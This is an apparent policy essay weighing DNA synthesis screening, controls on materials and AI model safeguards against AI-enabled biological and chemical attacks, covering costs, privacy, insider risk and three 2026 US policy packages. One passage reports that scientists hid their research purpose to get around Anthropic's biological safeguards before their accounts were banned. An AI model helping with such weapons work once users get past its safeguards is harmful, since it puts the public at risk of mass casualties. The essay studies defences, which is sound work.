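Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control on materials stops half of all attempts. Suppose 60% of would-be attackers use open-weight models without safeguards, and safeguards stop half of the others. The material control alone would leave 50% of the risk, and safeguards alone would leave 80%. Together they would leave 40%, if they work independently. For a harm that needs only ordinary goods, the material control might stop nobody, leaving only the 20% reduction from safeguards.

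Anthropic (2026) argues for both in a policy framework it published in June. Its rules for AI developers would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in an independent evaluator. In extreme cases, a government agency could restrict a model already in use.

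The other half of Anthropic's framework is public investment to make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". This investment matters because the framework's rules for developers would miss any dangerous model from a company below the size limits. The rules also cover biological weapons but not chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or explosives, so preventing attacks with those would have to depend mainly on controls on materials. Anthropic has an interest in how governments divide this burden, since public spending on resilience would reduce the harm its own products might cause, though its proposals would also bind the company.

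Other researchers also recommend a mixture of measures. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), a paper with RAND co-authors, lists filters on AI tools as a priority alongside disease surveillance and enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment. Better enforcement can often begin without a new law.

### Are the physical barriers too weak to rely on?

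A third view is that physical barriers, at least in biology, already provide little protection. Anthropic's researchers argue that cheaper DNA, standard laboratory kits and easily available equipment have lowered material barriers that used to be a "passive" defence. According to IFP, the cost of the DNA needed to build a poliovirus has fallen by more than 99% since 2002.

Georgia Adamson and Gregory Allen describe a similar trend in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people. In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with fewer than two dozen technical members. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the American programme was far larger in scope and Aum's biological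 attacks failed. Still, some of the work clearly takes fewer people than it once did.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center say that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment still makes misuse difficult, but that insiders, open models and suppliers that don't screen can weaken this protection.

These are good reasons not to rely on difficulty that nobody planned, which tends to shrink as technology gets cheaper. They are weaker reasons to give up on deliberate controls, since a supplier can refuse a cheap order as easily as an expensive one. A control becomes more valuable once the price no longer deters anyone. The more serious worry is that the controls themselves will stop working. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, who have done as much as anyone to promote DNA screening, accept that this could happen.

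### Who bears the costs

Screening is cheap on average. IFP compares it with airport security, for which American passengers pay $5.60 per one-way trip, about 2% of an average domestic fare. Gathering the information for a customer check, which AI can do without human help, costs about $0.20.

Average costs understate the burden on small suppliers. Suppose staff training, audits and reporting cost $100,000 a year whatever the size of the company. A supplier with 100,000 orders a year would pay $1 per order, but one with 1,000 orders would pay $100, which is more than the price of the cheapest genes. Adamson and Allen advise that new security measures be no more burdensome than existing ones, and ideally less so. That's a reasonable aim for companies that already screen, but a company that doesn't screen today can't start without some extra work.

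Since the public receives most of the benefit, there is a good case for public money. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and Michael McQuade, Belfer Center, August 2026) proposes combining binding rules with incentives for organisations that undergo independent audits and screen sequences. The incentives would be tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits.

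AI companies might also reasonably pay a share of the cost of DNA screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the June letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory, and the rules would mainly burden another industry. Large DNA suppliers want those rules too, but if AI is what makes screening urgent, it seems unfair for small DNA companies and their customers to pay for all of it.

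Researchers in poorer countries could have more trouble passing the checks. Suppliers look partly at a customer's publications and institution, so a scientist with few publications at a new university may look suspicious for reasons unrelated to danger. Yet these countries have the most to gain from preventing a pandemic. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the global rollout was the fastest in history. A credential that suppliers everywhere accept would help if scientists outside the big research centres could get one.

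Such a credential also reduces privacy. IFP wants it partly because it could reveal suspicious patterns across several suppliers. Finding those patterns requires someone to keep a record of each scientist's purchases and suppliers, which a competitor might find valuable. Encryption can hide the designs, but not necessarily the customer's identity. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to pass warning signs to the police. A mistaken report would be more serious for an innocent customer than a refused order. Safeguards in AI models raise a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model could judge a user's intentions better with extensive access to personal information, but that this would create new security risks.

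Delay from DNA screening may bother scientists more than the price. Adamson and Allen propose using AI to sort DNA orders into four levels of risk. Orders that resemble nothing dangerous would go ahead without delay, and medium-risk orders might prompt questions for the customer. High-risk orders could need credentials or official approval, while an order for something that seemed capable of causing a pandemic would be blocked and reported to the government. This would confine most of the delay to a few customers. But it depends on software that can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and they were describing a future tool.

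### States, insiders and the case for spending on response

Controls on buyers are least effective against governments and people who already have access. CNAS (2024) notes that states have long been a considerable source of biological risk and that the Soviet programme was shockingly large, while terrorists and other non-state groups have tried repeatedly with limited success. On that record, screening mainly targets the people least likely to succeed. But CNAS also thinks states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

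AI developers may sometimes notice an insider whom a seller would miss. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including in biology and conventional weapons. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, scientists who got around Anthropic's biological safeguards had tried to hide the purpose of their research, and the company banned accounts. A supplier checking such customers might have found a real institution and a plausible order. However, Anthropic could see the conversations only because the scientists used its models.

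Some specialists would spend more of the money on responding to attacks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* calls for investment in AI-assisted disease surveillance, diagnostics, medical treatments and attribution (working out where an outbreak came from). The plan also includes DNA screening. Unlike controls on buyers, disease surveillance and vaccines also help against attacks by states and insiders.

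Attribution offers some protection, particularly against states, because a government that expects investigators to identify it has more reason to hold back. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade propose making permanent an American intelligence research project that developed ways to detect genetic engineering. They also propose a reference library of the identifying signs that different laboratories leave in their work. Attribution would do little to deter someone who doesn't mind being identified.

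Response can't replace prevention yet because it is too slow. IFP expects new vaccines and protective equipment to take years to develop and distribute, even with AI speeding up research, and presents screening as a way to gain time. Anthropic also warns that surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build and that nobody can set them up during a crisis. Vaccines also don't protect against bombs, guns or nerve agents.

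The two approaches don't compete much for money, because mandatory DNA screening would cost little compared with national health spending. Getting politicians' attention may be harder than finding the money.

### What the 2026 policy packages would do first

Three American policy packages published in 2026 have similar goals but different starting points.

Sam Weiss Evans, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), would start with the structure of government, by creating a single agency for biological safety and security. No American agency has the main job of detecting and preventing biological threats, and responsibility is spread across dozens. Evans calls the result a "whoops then fix" cycle, in which officials wait for something to go wrong, choose the nearest available solution and give the work to whichever agency is convenient. The Senate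 bill on DNA screening would move toward a single agency by requiring the White House to plan how to consolidate existing responsibilities.

Evans thinks such an agency could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades, and would have covered the whole step from digital designs to physical biology, not just "the narrow sequence screening slice". The 18-month estimate is a thought experiment and probably optimistic, because a new agency would still depend on presidents and Congress. A presidential order interrupted the 2024 screening framework.

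Sherwood-Randall and McQuade put rules for advanced AI models and automated laboratories first, followed by mandatory screening of DNA customers and sequences, identity checks for buyers of benchtop synthesizers, and safety rules for every laboratory, including cloud laboratories. They also propose measures for after an attack starts, including a reserve of private biotechnology capacity that the government could call on in an emergency, much as the American military can call on commercial airlines. Their 22 main recommendations cover threats from states and insiders better than a plan based on screening could. But because they want governments to treat the risks together, they give Congress little guidance on which measures to choose if it can manage only two or three.

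The working group behind the third package, from CSIS (2026), looked for risks that the government could reduce quickly. Its aims are to modernise disease surveillance, improve laboratory safety and security, rebuild American biodefence, and strengthen response and recovery. Adamson and Allen's earlier CSIS paper puts money for technical experts first. They would fund NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. When they wrote, the White House had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, or nearly 30%.

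Funding NIST looks like the best first step. The November policy on synthetic DNA can't work properly until NIST has tested the screening tools and suppliers, and Congress can fund NIST faster than it can create an agency. A law that covers every buyer should come next. Neither step would prevent Congress from creating Evans's agency later.

All three packages are about biology, so they leave out the American chemical site rules that lapsed in 2023. Restoring the watchlist checks on staff that those rules required may be the cheapest improvement outside biology, and it would address the risk from insiders, whom most other controls miss.
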